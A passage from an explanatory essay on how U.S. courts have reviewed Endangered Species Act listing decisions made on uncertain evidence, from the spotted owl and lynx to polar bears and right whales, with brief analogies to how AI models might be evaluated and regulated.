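That is a benefit, but it gives an agency little reason to look for evidence it would rather not find. For wildlife the problem is tolerable, because universities, states and campaign groups can count animals themselves. Outsiders can also test a released AI model, but they usually can't test an unreleased one, and they rarely get its weights. If Congress copied the phrase into an AI law and did nothing else, the "available" data might be little more than what the developer chose to hand over. The EU can address this problem by demanding access to a model. The species law has no close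 equivalent to this power because it hardly needs one.

### What "solely" excludes

Under the official text on govinfo, the services must base listings "solely" on the data. Congress added that word in 1982, according to the amendment notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. The Reagan administration had been applying cost-benefit analysis to listings, and few new species were being listed. The House committee behind the amendment wrote that economic considerations "have no relevance" to a species' status. The "commercial data" in the Act are trade records, such as the number of skins sold, not estimates of what a listing would cost.

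When deciding whether to list a species, a service must take account of what states and foreign governments are already doing to protect it, since that affects the risk. The service must consider economic impact later, when it designates critical habitat, the areas essential to a listed species' conservation. The Act thus separates deciding how much danger a species is in from part of deciding what to do about it. An AI statute could likewise keep a model's commercial value out of the finding about its capabilities and have regulators consider it when choosing a restriction.

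In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court said the data rule is also meant to prevent economic harm. Ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon had sued over a Fish and Wildlife Service opinion that would keep more water in reservoirs for two endangered fish. The Court unanimously rejected the government's argument that people with purely economic interests could not use this part of the Act. Justice Scalia wrote that the rule exists to prevent decisions based on speculation or surmise, and that another objective, perhaps the main one, was to avoid needless economic harm from officials "zealously but unintelligently pursuing their environmental objectives".

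That case concerned the review of a federal project, but Congress used the same phrase for listings. On this account, the cost of a listing can't influence the finding, but it is one reason to require a proper basis for it, so the rule protects businesses as well as animals. AI developers would presumably make the same argument about a similar rule for models.

*Bennett* and the tortoise case are in some tension, since inconclusive data and surmise can be hard to tell apart. The usual way to reconcile them is that an official may draw an uncertain inference from actual data but may not fill a gap in the data with a guess. It is harder to say how far into the future that inference can extend, and courts have mostly worked that out in cases about climate projections.

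### Reviewers, comments and published data

The services rely on procedure for much of their quality control. Under a 1994 policy, they ask three independent specialists to review the science behind a proposed listing. A companion policy requires their biologists to gather and fairly assess information that contradicts the service's position. The Fish and Wildlife Service now usually puts the biology in a separate report, called a species status assessment, which describes the species' condition and prospects without recommending a decision. Reviewers can then criticize the science without arguing about the species' legal status.

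The Act requires each proposed and final rule to include a summary of the data and to show how the data relate to the rule. The service must hold a public hearing if anyone requests one in time. If it overrules a state wildlife agency's objections, it must give that agency a written justification. A summary of the data is not always enough. In 1994 a federal court threw out the listing of a California songbird, the coastal gnatcatcher, because the service had not released the raw measurements from a key study.

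These procedures compensate for the low minimum standard for data quality. An agency may rely on a poor survey, but it has to show the survey to people who can recognize its flaws. A law that combined "best available" evidence with secret tests like the NSA's would keep the wildlife model's permissive standard but lose most of the checks on it.

### The regulations since 2024

The Act's listing test has stayed the same, but the regulations that interpret it have changed. The first Trump administration revised them in 2019, the Biden administration revised them in 2024, and in November 2025 the services proposed restoring the 2019 text (Federal Register, 2025).

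The 2019 rule removed the phrase "without reference to possible economic or other impacts" from the regulation on how the services make listing decisions. The 2024 rule restored it, and the 2025 proposal would remove it again. The services argue that the phrase is unnecessary because the word "solely" in the Act already excludes such impacts. Congressional Research Service's *Final Rules Changing Endangered Species Act Regulations* explains that the 2019 change let the services mention the economic effects of a listing, although the Act still barred them from considering those effects in the decision. Officials who have read a cost estimate may find it hard to disregard.

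The proposal would also change how far ahead the services look. Under the 2019 version, the "foreseeable future" extends "only so far" as the services can reasonably determine that both the threats and the species' responses are likely. The services prefer this version because it makes that requirement clear. The difference may be small, since the California court thought the two versions appeared synonymous.

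A third change concerns removing species from the list. Under the 2019 text, which does not mention recovery, the only test is whether the species still meets the definition of endangered or threatened. The services argue that the test for removing a species should be the same as the test for listing it.

The White House had begun reviewing the changes by June 24, 2026 (Stevenson, *White House tees up review of endangered species regulations*, 2026). The services had told the California court that they expected to submit final rules for publication by October 31. Two other rules became final on July 21 and took effect on August 20 (Beveridge & Diamond, *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions*, 2026). They cover protections for threatened species and the areas that the Fish and Wildlife Service can leave out of critical habitat, so they affect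 the consequences of a listing, not the evidence for one.

### How much danger is "in danger"?

Both sides in American politics accuse the services of abusing science. *The Endangered Species Act and "Sound Science"* (Congressional Research Service, 2013) describes critics who see "junk science" in the services' decisions and others who see political interference. The main scholarly criticism is that listing decisions cannot be made on science alone, so better science would not answer it. The law professor Holly Doremus made this argument in *Listing Decisions Under the Endangered Species Act* (1997). Biologists may be able to estimate a species' chance of extinction, but how large a chance makes it "endangered" depends on how much risk society is willing to accept.

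Suppose biologists estimate that a whale population has a 5 percent chance of extinction within 100 years. The marine service's recovery plan for the fin whale would keep a species in the endangered category if that chance was above 1 percent. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which compiles the best-known global list of species at risk, sets the threshold for its lowest threatened category, "vulnerable", at 10 percent over the same period, so the population would not qualify by that criterion alone. The service and the union could accept the same estimate and still disagree about the population's status, and more surveys of whales would not show which threshold was right.

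Under the Act, science alone does not settle how much extinction risk justifies a listing. Congress chose the words "in danger of extinction" and left the services to apply them to each species. Officials with relevant expertise make that value judgment in a published rule, with reasons that the public can criticize and a court can review. A fixed percentage would be more predictable, but the same figure would not suit most species equally well, and for many of them nobody can calculate a believable probability of extinction.

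This is a persuasive account of how the Act could work, but in practice the word "solely" discourages a service from stating what risk it finds unacceptable. If it openly set the limit at 5 percent, it could be accused of going beyond the data, so it is safer to present the whole decision as biology. The fin whale plan shows that a service can state a number, but most listing decisions describe the threats at length and then conclude, without giving one, that the species is or is not in danger of extinction.

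## When have courts overturned species-listing decisions?

The services have wide freedom to decide how much danger justifies listing a species, and they may act on poor data. Courts have still overturned many of their decisions, usually because a service ignored its own experts, required more certainty than the Act does, changed its position without explaining why, or was inconsistent about which animals it was assessing. Judges have rarely said that they overturned a decision because they found the other side's study more convincing.

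### The owl

The northern spotted owl nests in the old-growth forests of the Pacific Northwest, which are valuable for their timber. In 1987, conservation groups petitioned to list the owl. That December, the Fish and Wildlife Service decided that listing was not warranted and said it needed more information on population trends.

The Service had asked Mark Shaffer, its own specialist in population viability, to review the evidence. He concluded that continued logging of old growth would probably drive the owl to extinction in the foreseeable future, and outside reviewers agreed. The Service relied on another biologist, Mark Boyce, for the opposite view, but Boyce objected that he had not reached that conclusion.

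In *Northern Spotted Owl v. Hodel* (1988), District Judge Thomas Zilly found the Service's refusal to list the owl arbitrary. The Service could disagree with Shaffer only if it offered a credible alternative explanation, and its file contained no expert analysis that supported its decision. Zilly gave the Service 90 days to supply the missing analysis but didn't order it to list the owl. A few months later, Congress's auditors reported that managers had rewritten parts of the biologists' report in ways that made a refusal easier to justify.

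The Service then changed its answer. It proposed a listing in 1989 and listed the owl as threatened in June 1990.

### The lynx

In October 1994, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's biologists in the Rocky Mountain region finished a 50-page proposal to list the Canada lynx in the lower 48 states. They considered it endangered in the southern Rockies, the Great Lakes and the Northeast, and threatened in the Northwest and northern Rockies. One regional director objected, but none of the Service's biologists or lynx experts did.

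The Service's acting director rejected the proposal in a five-page memo that cited no studies or experts. He wrote that the biologists had not provided "any conclusive evidence" of real threats to the lynx.

In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Babbitt* (1997), District Judge Gladys Kessler set aside the Service's refusal to list the species. She held that the acting director had applied the wrong test by demanding conclusive evidence, when the Act requires only the best available data. She noted that when the Service listed the owl, it had said it was "not obligated to have data on all aspects of a species' biology". The government's lawyers argued that the acting director had applied the right test. But he had used the phrase "conclusive evidence" twice in his memo and underlined it once, and lawyers can't replace an agency's reasons in court.

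Kessler also found that the Service had its facts wrong. The Service had said that the lynx still occupied much of its historic range, but studies in its own file showed that the animal had disappeared from about 17 states and might number only several hundred in the lower 48. It had also said that trapping pressure was historically low, but one study attributed 86 percent of lynx deaths to trapping. The government never filed a statement disputing the conservation groups' version of the facts, which made this part of the case easier.

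The ruling does not require a listing whenever the evidence is uncertain. A judge in the goshawk litigation later noted that evidence can be inconclusive and still strongly suggest that a species is safe. Kessler also cited an older appeals ruling that gave species "the benefit of the doubt". In 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that kind of presumption in a case about lobster fishing and whales, but Kessler's point about conclusive evidence doesn't depend on the presumption.

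The judge gave the Fish and Wildlife Service 60 days to decide again. The Service then accepted that the lynx qualified for protection but gave other species priority. In *Other Species Ahead of Canada Lynx for Protection Under Endangered Species Act* (1997), it acknowledged that it could confirm lynx in only four states. Less than three years earlier, it had said that they occupied much of their original range.

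After further litigation, the Service listed the lynx as threatened in March 2000. The groups sued again, seeking the stronger status of endangered. In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Norton* (2002), Kessler sent back the Service's finding that three of the lynx's four regions together did not make up a significant portion of its range. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2003) reconsidered and kept the lynx listed as threatened.

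### The walrus

Pacific walruses rest on sea ice between dives for food, and the ice is shrinking. In 2011 the Service found, in a long and detailed document, that the walrus qualified for listing but that other species had higher priority. In October 2017 it decided that the walrus no longer qualified. It gave its reasons in about three pages and referred readers to a much longer biological assessment. Its main argument was that walruses seemed to be adapting to the loss of ice.

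A district judge in Alaska upheld the new decision, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that ruling in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Haaland* (2021). The court accepted that the Service could change its mind without proving that its new view was better than its old one. But an agency that contradicts its own earlier findings has to explain why it is disregarding them. The assessment contained new information about walruses, but the Service did not explain, there or in its three-page decision, why that information undid its specific findings of 2011.

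The court told the Service to explain its decision but left it free to reach the same conclusion. The ruling came more than 13 years after the Center for Biological Diversity filed its petition.

The detail of the 2011 finding made the reversal harder to defend, because the Service later had to address each specific danger it had described. The lynx memo shows the risk of writing less the first time, as a cautious official might decide to do in response.

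### Which animals count?

Before an agency can decide whether a species is in danger, it has to decide which animals belong to that species. In 2002 a federal court sent back the Fish and Wildlife Service's decision not to list the westslope cutthroat trout, a fish of western streams that interbreeds with other trout. The Service had named interbreeding as a threat but included hybrids in the population it assessed, and the court found no rationale for this in the record. *Endangered Species* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes the case.

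The Service did much better with the southwestern willow flycatcher, a small songbird that it has listed as endangered since 1995. The Act protects subspecies as well as species. If this bird is not a true subspecies, the listing fails, no matter how few are left.

Biologists can test whether a species has separate subspecies by plotting a trait, such as plumage color, across its range. If the trait changes gradually from north to south, the birds are probably adapting to the climate. An abrupt change over a short distance is evidence of separate subspecies.

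In 2015 the biologist Robert Zink reanalyzed other researchers' data and found only gradual change. The New Mexico Cattle Growers' Association and several other groups then petitioned to remove the bird from the list, relying heavily on his article. The Service reviewed the scientific literature, including a published rebuttal of Zink by Tad Theimer and colleagues. In December 2017 it kept the bird on the list and explained why in a 91-page report.

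In the report, the Service found that Zink had graphed the genetic data incorrectly and that a correct analysis showed a step at the boundary between subspecies. It considered both sides' plumage analyses reasonable but preferred Theimer's because he had used methods designed for studying such boundaries. It gave Zink's work on birdsong less weight because the original song data were not fully available.

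The ranchers argued that the Service's test could never be proved wrong, since researchers could get either answer by choosing which birds to include. Judge Cornelia Pillard, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this argument in *New Mexico Cattle Growers' Association v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2025). The ranchers had not raised the objection with the Service, and their own petition had relied on the same test. She wrote that the argument would have failed anyway, because the results of every empirical study depend on choices about data and design.

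Pillard said the Service had to define "subspecies" and explain how scientists apply that definition in practice. It also had to examine the relevant studies, give rational reasons for finding some more convincing than others, and explain why the petition's counterarguments did not persuade it. The Act and the general rules of judicial review require no more, so the Service did not have to settle the dispute among ornithologists or show that no reasonable scientist could agree with Zink.

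The ranchers also complained that the Service had merely counted how many scientists took each side. The court found that the Service had treated the weight of published opinion as one consideration among many, which was acceptable, and the flycatcher stayed on the list.

An AI developer who complains that an evaluation depends on the testers' choices would probably get a similar answer. But Pillard's confidence rested partly on peer review and rival studies, which a classified test mostly lacks.

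### A refusal upheld on thin data

Courts upheld protection for both the flycatcher and the desert tortoise. They have also upheld refusals to list species, including one that looks doubtful in hindsight. *Square Pegs and Round Holes*, a 2003 survey of the case law by Brennan, Roth and two other practicing lawyers, describes a dispute over the beluga whales of Cook Inlet in Alaska. The marine service had declined to list them under the Endangered Species Act and instead gave them a lesser status under another law.

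Both sides agreed that hunting by Alaska Natives was the main cause of the whales' decline, but they disagreed about whether a moratorium on hunting would be enough to sustain the population. The marine service had a study suggesting that it would. The plaintiffs' expert replied that there was too little data to model chance events, which can wipe out a small population even after hunting stops.

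In 2001 the judge excluded the expert's statement because the agency did not have it when it made its decision. He added that the statement would not have changed the result, since an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts. He also accepted that political considerations might have been "lurking in the corridors", but saw no proof that they had decided the matter. An agency memo had listed the Alaska congressional delegation's opposition to a listing among the advantages of the milder status, and one of the agency's own experts had written that most knowledgeable scientists would support a listing "in the absence of politics".

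Hunting nearly stopped, but the whales did not recover. In 2008 the marine service listed them as endangered. The court's earlier ruling was still correct on the law, because the court had decided only that the agency's prediction was reasonable when made.

### How often do the services win?

The clearest count, now more than twenty years old, comes from GAO. It found 17 federal court cases decided in fiscal years 1999 to 2002 in which a court issued an opinion related to the Fish and Wildlife Service's listing decisions. The Service lost 11, mostly because it had missed deadlines.

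The Service lost only two cases over its use of scientific data: the trout case and one about the Sacramento splittail, a California fish it had listed as threatened. In the splittail case, regional water authorities pointed to a study suggesting that the fish was resilient and becoming more abundant, and the court found no sign that the Service had considered it. The Service lost two more cases, one of them about the goshawk, because it had not properly assessed whether the species was at risk in a "significant portion" of its range.

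The Service lost about two-thirds of the cases, but only about an eighth on scientific grounds. GAO warned against treating the second figure as proof that the science was good. An official in the Interior Department's legal office had told GAO that plaintiffs often avoid scientific arguments because they think other arguments are stronger.

GAO did have other evidence in the Service's favor. Outside reviewers commented on 54 of the listings the Service completed in those years, and for 48 of those, all the reviewers who commented supported the listing. By March 2003 the Service had removed only ten of more than 1,200 listed American species because new information showed that they did not belong on the list. But these figures are mostly about species the Service chose to protect, so they can't show how many it wrongly refused to list. The decisions that judges overturned in the owl, lynx,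 walrus and trout cases were all refusals.

These outcomes do not establish that the services err mainly by refusing to list species, or that judges favor wildlife, because the two sides may choose their cases differently. Feller (2014) made this argument in *Have Judges Gone Wild?*, a response to a study of lawsuits over federal wilderness areas. In that study, environmental groups won 52 percent of their cases, while people who wanted more use of the land or stronger private rights won 14 percent. Ninety percent of the suits for more protection came from national or regional organizations, which could pick the strongest of many possible cases. Most plaintiffs on the other side were individuals or businesses with a stake in one place, who sued only over that place.

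He draws a comparison with criminal trials. American prosecutors face the heaviest burden of proof in the law, yet they win more than 80 percent of their cases, largely because they don't bring weak ones. By the same reasoning, a conservation group could have a high success rate against an agency that usually obeys the law.

Figures for other agencies give some sense of scale but don't solve this problem. The Forest Service won 53.8 percent of 1,125 land management cases filed between 1989 and 2008, according to testimony published by the House Natural Resources Committee. Those cases include settlements and cover a much wider range of decisions than species listings.

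More recent listing cases have had mixed outcomes. In 2025, besides the flycatcher ruling, district courts overturned refusals to list the gray wolf in the western United States and two species of Joshua tree, according to the law firm blog Endangered Species Law and Policy. These three rulings from one year are also too few to establish a rate.

### Contrary evidence and the right test

Brennan and colleagues found that the agency generally wins when each side brings its own scientists. The beluga and flycatcher cases fit this pattern. In the owl case, however, all the qualified people who had given an opinion were on one side. The splittail case was about a study that the Service had apparently not considered. The Service also weakened its case by never responding to concerns from California's wildlife department, which the judge regarded as a fellow public agency with the same duty to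 protect the environment rather than as a partisan.

Kessler's lynx opinion fits this pattern less well because she came close to weighing the evidence. She compared the acting director's statements with the studies one by one and called the evidence against him overwhelming. She did not have to choose between studies because he had cited none. If he had cited even one respectable study that supported his view of trapping and explained why he trusted it, she would have had a harder time rejecting that view. He would still have lost the case because he demanded conclusive evidence.

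One exception, though not a listing case, was a dispute about fishing and protected wildlife in the North Pacific. The judge found both sides' evidence credible and ruled for the environmental groups on a temporary order, partly because the Act calls for caution when federal agencies approve activities that could harm listed species.

Ignoring evidence is also harder to distinguish from weighing it badly in a lawsuit than in theory. Brennan and colleagues describe how plaintiffs recast a scientific disagreement as a procedural failure, because a judge can then rule for them without seeming to choose between experts. For example, plaintiffs who think the Service gave a study too little weight claim instead that it failed to consider an important part of the problem. Some of the pattern may therefore reflect how lawyers and judges describe these cases, and not only what decides them.

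The most damaging evidence against an agency's decision is often in its own file. Courts have been more willing to overturn a decision when the agency's own staff disagreed and nobody resolved the disagreement in writing than when the objections came from outside critics, whom an agency can usually answer or outnumber. In the hypothetical AI case, the staff were evenly split, so the head of the agency could probably side with either half, as long as the decision dealt with the other half's arguments. Overruling a unanimous staff in five pages would be much riskier. Such a rule may lead managers to discourage staff from writing down their doubts, or to edit those doubts out, as the auditors found in the owl case.

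### Years of delay

Even a successful lawsuit can take longer than the whole listing process is supposed to. The Service listed the owl 19 months after Zilly's ruling and two and a half years after refusing to list it. It listed the lynx three years after Kessler's first ruling and more than five years after the refusal. The law professor Kristina Daugirdas cites a study of decisions that appeals courts sent back to federal agencies in 1984 and 1985. The agencies finished almost two-thirds of them within a year, but one in ten was still pending almost five years later.

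Whether a species is already listed matters a great deal during these years. When a judge sets aside a refusal to list a species, it stays unlisted while the service reconsiders, so conservation groups can win in court without gaining any protection for it in the meantime. A species that is already listed may keep its protection throughout the dispute, as the flycatcher did for the ten years between the ranchers' petition and the appeals court's ruling. The status of an AI model during a dispute would likewise depend on whether it was on the market when the dispute began.

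Lawsuits also affect species they don't involve. GAO's *Environmental Litigation* counted 141 suits over missed deadlines in fiscal years 2005 to 2015, most of them about petitions to list species. When a judge orders a decision on one animal by a certain date, the biologists who write it have to put other work aside. GAO's 2003 report described how lawsuits had come to dominate the critical habitat program, and how the Service could no longer concentrate on work it thought would protect species better.

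### The same answer with better reasons

All this effort may produce only a longer document, and courts do not promise more. In a ruling that Daugirdas quotes, the appeals court in Washington told the Environmental Protection Agency that it was not asking for any particular result, "only a reasoned one". Kessler likewise noted that the lynx groups could not ask her to order a listing and could get, at most, a proposed rule or a new decision.

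The trout case supports the objection. The Service reconsidered, explained why it would count fish with limited interbreeding as part of the population, and in 2003 again declined to list the trout. The appeals court in Washington upheld that decision in 2008. The splittail case is less clear. The Service took the fish off the list in 2003, but the Interior Department's inspector general later criticized the role of an official who had edited the decision and owned farmland in the fish's range. The Service reconsidered and in 2010 still found that listing was not warranted.

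The Service later listed the owl and the lynx. Nearly every expert who had studied the evidence for the Service already favored protection, so it could have written little to defend a refusal. Its position on the trout was defensible, but it had failed to explain it. A duty to give reasons seems most likely to change a decision when the evidence was strongly against it from the start, because an agency with a respectable case can usually fix its explanation and keep its decision.

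A court's power to demand reasons also does little to stop an agency from giving a species less protection than biologists proposed. In 1994 the biologists proposed classifying the lynx as endangered in the southern Rockies, the Great Lakes and the Northeast. After two rulings against the Service, and what a letter from Defenders of Wildlife called a "nearly fifteen-year legal battle", the lynx was still listed only as threatened in all three regions.

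## Can a regulator act on forecasts and incomplete evidence?

In 2008 the Fish and Wildlife Service listed the polar bear as threatened, mainly because of a forecast. There were still 20,000 to 25,000 polar bears, whereas the lynx had already disappeared from about 17 states when the Service refused to list it. Courts have let federal wildlife agencies act on forecasts like this, even when the forecasters admit that their models are flawed. They have been stricter with officials who cite uncertainty as a reason not to protect a species. But in 2023 an appeals court also rejected a decision in which officials had resolved their doubts in a species' favor.

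### The polar bear

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Fish and Wildlife Service's listing of the polar bear in *In re Polar Bear Endangered Species Act Listing* (2013). The challengers, who included the State of Alaska and a hunters' group, did not dispute that polar bears hunt seals from sea ice, that the ice is shrinking, or that climate models project it will keep shrinking. They argued that the Service had not shown that losing the ice would put the species in danger of extinction within 45 years.

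The Service set the "foreseeable future" at 45 years because the main climate models gave similar projections until about the middle of the century. The emissions scenarios behind those projections follow similar paths until 2040 or 2050 and then diverge, because they are based on different assumptions about population, technology and regulation. The court accepted that the foreseeable future could end where the models' projections diverged.

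The US Geological Survey had also built two models of future bear numbers. The first multiplied the current density of bears by the projected area of ice, so a region that lost 40 percent of its ice would lose 40 percent of its bears. The Survey conceded that the assumption of constant density was "almost certainly not valid". The second also accounted for many other pressures on the bears, but the Service described it as an early prototype.

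The court upheld the listing despite these flaws because the Service had explained them, published the full report for comment and used the models only to confirm "the general direction and magnitude" of a decline that other evidence already indicated. For example, bears in western Hudson Bay, near the southern edge of the range, were already declining. The court distinguished earlier cases in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not explained why its rules were still justified despite its models' faults. The Service might have lost too if its decision had depended on an exact number from either model.

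It also helped that the climate models seemed to underestimate the loss of summer ice, which was disappearing about 30 years ahead of their average projection. A model that underestimates a danger can still support a finding that the danger is likely.

The challengers argued that the Service had to use "likely" to mean 67 to 90 percent certainty, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, defines it. The court found that the Service had used this definition only for the climate forecasts. It held that the Service could use the word's ordinary meaning for the bears and did not have to state a probability.

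This was a fairly easy case because thirteen of the fourteen outside reviewers had supported the proposal and the challengers' lawyer conceded that the Service had used the best available data.

### The bearded seal

The marine service went further in 2012, when it listed the bearded seals of the Bering and Chukchi seas as threatened. It had no reliable count of the seals and no evidence that their numbers had fallen. But the seals give birth and nurse their pups on ice over shallow water, where food is plentiful, and the service projected that by 2095 this ice would be gone from several of their breeding areas during the months when they needed it.

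A district judge in Alaska struck down the seals' listing under the Endangered Species Act. He wanted a forecast of how far the population would fall, the population size below which the seals would face extinction, and the probability of reaching that size by a given date. The Ninth Circuit reversed his decision in *Alaska Oil and Gas Association v. Pritzker* (2016), because the data he wanted did not exist and the Act does not require "ironclad" evidence. Under his approach, the service could not have protected the seals until they were already declining.

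The service knew that climate projections became much less reliable after 2050. It therefore compared the models with past observations of ice in each sea and kept those that performed well. Six models passed in some areas, but only one passed in the western Bering Sea. The service then ran medium and high emissions scenarios and published the limits of the method, and the court considered these steps enough.

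Petersen (2016), in *Ninth Circuit Decision Based on Projections of Climate Change Impacts*, a note for a law firm's clients, pointed out that the ruling extended the foreseeable future almost 50 years beyond any earlier listing. But the court also had a second reason, which makes the ruling less dramatic. The much firmer projections for 2050 already showed no ice in the Bering Sea in May and June. Even if warming stopped then, the seals would have lost most of what they needed.

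The court's defense of the later projections is less convincing. It quoted a reviewer who thought that scientists were probably underestimating the uncertainty in 80-year predictions by a wide margin, which weakens the case for relying on them. In 2018 another panel of the same court had to apply the ruling to a related seal. The judges wrote that they "may have reached a different conclusion" but that the earlier decision bound them (Ninth Circuit, 2018).

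### Doubt as a reason to do nothing

Wolverines den in deep snow, and at most about 300 of them live in the lower 48 states. In 2010 Copeland and colleagues compared satellite images of spring snow with the locations of 562 dens. About 98 percent of the dens were in places where snow had lasted until mid-May in at least one of seven years, and the rest turned out to be in snow too. A year later, McKelvey and colleagues projected that their study area in the western mountains would keep 67 percent of its spring snow cover by 2045 and 37 percent by 2085. The Fish and Wildlife Service relied on both studies when it proposed in 2013 to list the wolverine as threatened.

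Several western states objected, and in August 2014 the Service withdrew the proposal. It now thought that nobody could predict how wolverines would respond to the loss of snow "with an acceptable degree of certainty". It argued that the snow projections were too coarse and that biologists did not know whether wolverines used snow for warmth, for protection from predators or to keep food cold.

In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Jewell* (2016), Judge Dana Christensen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana found that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had acted arbitrarily when it withdrew its proposal to list the wolverine as threatened. No study of wolverines had used finer climate projections than the ones the Service rejected, so the Service was demanding more certainty than the field had reached. He thought it bordered on the absurd to dismiss the loss of snow because nobody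 had proved exactly why wolverines needed it.

The Service had similarly concluded that inbreeding was not a threat, because nobody had documented any harm from it. But its own figures put the effective population in the northern Rockies, roughly the number of animals that breed, at about 35. Studies suggested that a population needs at least 50 to keep its genetic diversity for even a few generations. Wolverines are also so hard to observe that researchers might never document the harm.

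The wolverine ruling is easier to criticize than the lynx ruling, because this time scientists disagreed. Two of the seven outside reviewers challenged the snow studies, and both had co-written the 2010 paper. The Service also had a reasonable argument that den sites did not limit the population. If there are far more good sites than wolverines, many sites could disappear without the population declining. Christensen gave this argument little attention. He suspected that the Service had reversed itself because of pressure from western states, and he may have been right, but a more deferential judge could have upheld the Service's decision.

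He ended his opinion by writing that the time to protect the wolverine "is now". The Service refused again in 2020, and conservation groups sued again, in a complaint published by Earthjustice (2020). The Service listed the wolverine in November 2023.

### No evidence of decline

Christensen relied partly on *Tucson Herpetological Society v. Salazar*, a 2009 Ninth Circuit ruling about the flat-tailed horned lizard. This desert animal is hard to count because it freezes or buries itself in sand when people approach. The Service proposed listing it in 1993 but later withdrew the proposal, partly because it believed the lizard was persisting across most of its range. According to Courthouse News' *Lizard Gets Another Shot at Protection*, the court found the population data too inconclusive to support that belief. The court ruled that the Service could not treat a lack of evidence that the lizard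 was declining as evidence that it was surviving.

A survey that finds no decline is strong evidence only if it would probably have detected a real one. Suppose biologists think beforehand that a decline is as likely as not, and that the survey never reports a decline that isn't there. If it would detect a real decline nine times in ten, a negative result cuts the probability of a decline from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If it would detect one only one time in ten, the probability falls only to about 47 percent. The lizard surveys seem to have been closer to the second case. Tests that find no danger in an AI model can be weak evidence of safety for the same reason.

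The ruling required the Service to stop drawing a bad inference from the data, but the Service could still refuse to protect the lizard on other grounds. A district judge reinstated the 1993 proposal (Los Angeles Times, *Flat-tailed horned lizard gets boost from Arizona judge*, 2009), but in March 2011 the Service again decided against listing. *The lizard slithers off into the sunset of recovery* (Schiff, 2011), written for a property-rights law group, welcomed the decision.

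The Service took the Yellowstone grizzly off the list in 2007 after about two decades of population growth, but beetles and disease were killing the whitebark pines whose seeds the bears eat. The Service expected the bears to find other food. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit held that the evidence did not support this expectation, according to ELR's case summary *Greater Yellowstone Coalition v. Servheen* (2011). Substantial data linked the supply of seeds to the bears' survival and reproduction, and no data showed that their numbers would hold steady without it.

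Whitebark pines grow high in the mountains, and a bear that looks for food lower down is more likely to meet people and be killed. The court therefore called the search for other food "part of the problem, not an answer to it", according to *Protections Upheld for Yellowstone Grizzly Bears*, a statement from Earthjustice, which represented the winning side. The Service won on a separate question, whether existing regulations protected the bears adequately, but it lost the case, and the bears stayed on the list.

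### A double standard?

Officials could list the seal on the basis of an uncertain forecast, but they could not refuse to list the wolverine because a forecast was uncertain. This may be partly a double standard, but much of the difference lies in how the officials reasoned. The marine service had some evidence for each step from melting ice to fewer seals, and it disclosed the weak points. In the lizard case, officials treated a gap in the data as if it were a finding. Officials can successfully defend a refusal with even thin evidence, as the marine service did with the beluga study.

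Some lawyers want judges to go further and give the species the benefit of any doubt. Horan (2017), in *Defenders of Wildlife v. Jewell (D. Mont. 2016)*, argues that Congress meant the services to follow the precautionary principle. She cites the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. Under that version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

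Murphy and Weiland (2016), in *Guidance on the Use of Best Available Science*, make nearly the opposite complaint, that courts let the services rely on weak science. One example is the delta smelt, a small California fish that can die when pumps draw water out of its habitat. The Fish and Wildlife Service restricted pumping based on raw counts of smelt collected at the pumps. Losing a thousand fish would be a disaster for a population of ten thousand but trivial for one of ten million, and outside reviewers had recommended adjusting the counts for population size. The Ninth Circuit agreed that this would have been better but upheld the Service's conclusion.

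### The lobster fishery

The D.C. Circuit addressed the benefit of the doubt in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023). Fewer than 400 North Atlantic right whales were left, and some die after getting tangled in fishing rope. The service estimated that the fishery was killing about 46 whales a decade, although officials had traced only two documented deaths in nine years to US fisheries.

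The low count was weak evidence that the fishery was harmless, because people never find most dead whales and often cannot trace the rope on those they do find. So the service had to estimate. Where data were missing, it chose pessimistic assumptions, because it believed that Congress required it to give the whale "the benefit of the doubt", a phrase from a 1979 congressional report.

The court rejected this approach because the phrase is not in the Act. The Act's standard is what is "likely", so the service must make its best estimate, not assume the worst. The court added that when Congress wants an agency to take a precautionary approach, it writes that into the law.

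Simple arithmetic supports the court. Suppose an estimate depends on three independent quantities, and for each one an official picks a value so bad that the true value has only a 10 percent chance of being as bad or worse. The chance that all three are at least that bad is one in a thousand, so the combined scenario is not likely, even though each choice may look like reasonable caution.

The lobster case arose under Section 7 of the Act rather than the listing process. Section 7 requires federal agencies to "insure" that what they do or permit is not likely to jeopardize a species already on the list. *Fearful Asymmetry* (Brandon, 2015) explains that a finding of jeopardy can stop a major project whatever the cost, and that Section 7, unlike the listing process, has no public comment stage. Brandon thought this arrangement favored industry and wanted judges to examine the science more closely,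 but in the lobster case closer examination helped the industry.

The court's reasoning probably applies to listings too, because the definition of a threatened species also uses the word "likely" and lacks the word "insure", which was the best textual argument for caution in Section 7. If it does apply, Horan's view that missing data should count in favor of the species is hard to defend in that court. The polar bear listing would survive, because the Service concluded from evidence, without a presumption, that the species was likely to become endangered.

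### Lead and benzene

Other US laws allow more precaution. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in stages. Lead was known to be poisonous, but people also took it in from food, water and old paint, and no study could isolate the harm from car exhaust. The Clean Air Act let the agency control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that the phrase required proof of actual harm.

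In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit held by five votes to four that an agency can find a danger before anyone has been hurt, because to endanger people is to put them at risk. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" when the statute is precautionary and the evidence is at the frontier of science. The agency could draw conclusions from suspected relationships and imperfect data, but not from hunches.

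Wright also held that the severity of a harm can make up for a low probability. A 5 percent chance of harming a million people and a 50 percent chance of harming 100,000 both average 50,000 victims, so a law about endangerment can cover both. A law that requires harm to be "likely" would not cover the first, because a 5 percent chance is not likely, however severe the harm.

The agency's caution turned out to be justified. Between 1976 and 1980, average blood lead levels in the United States fell by more than a third as refiners used less lead.

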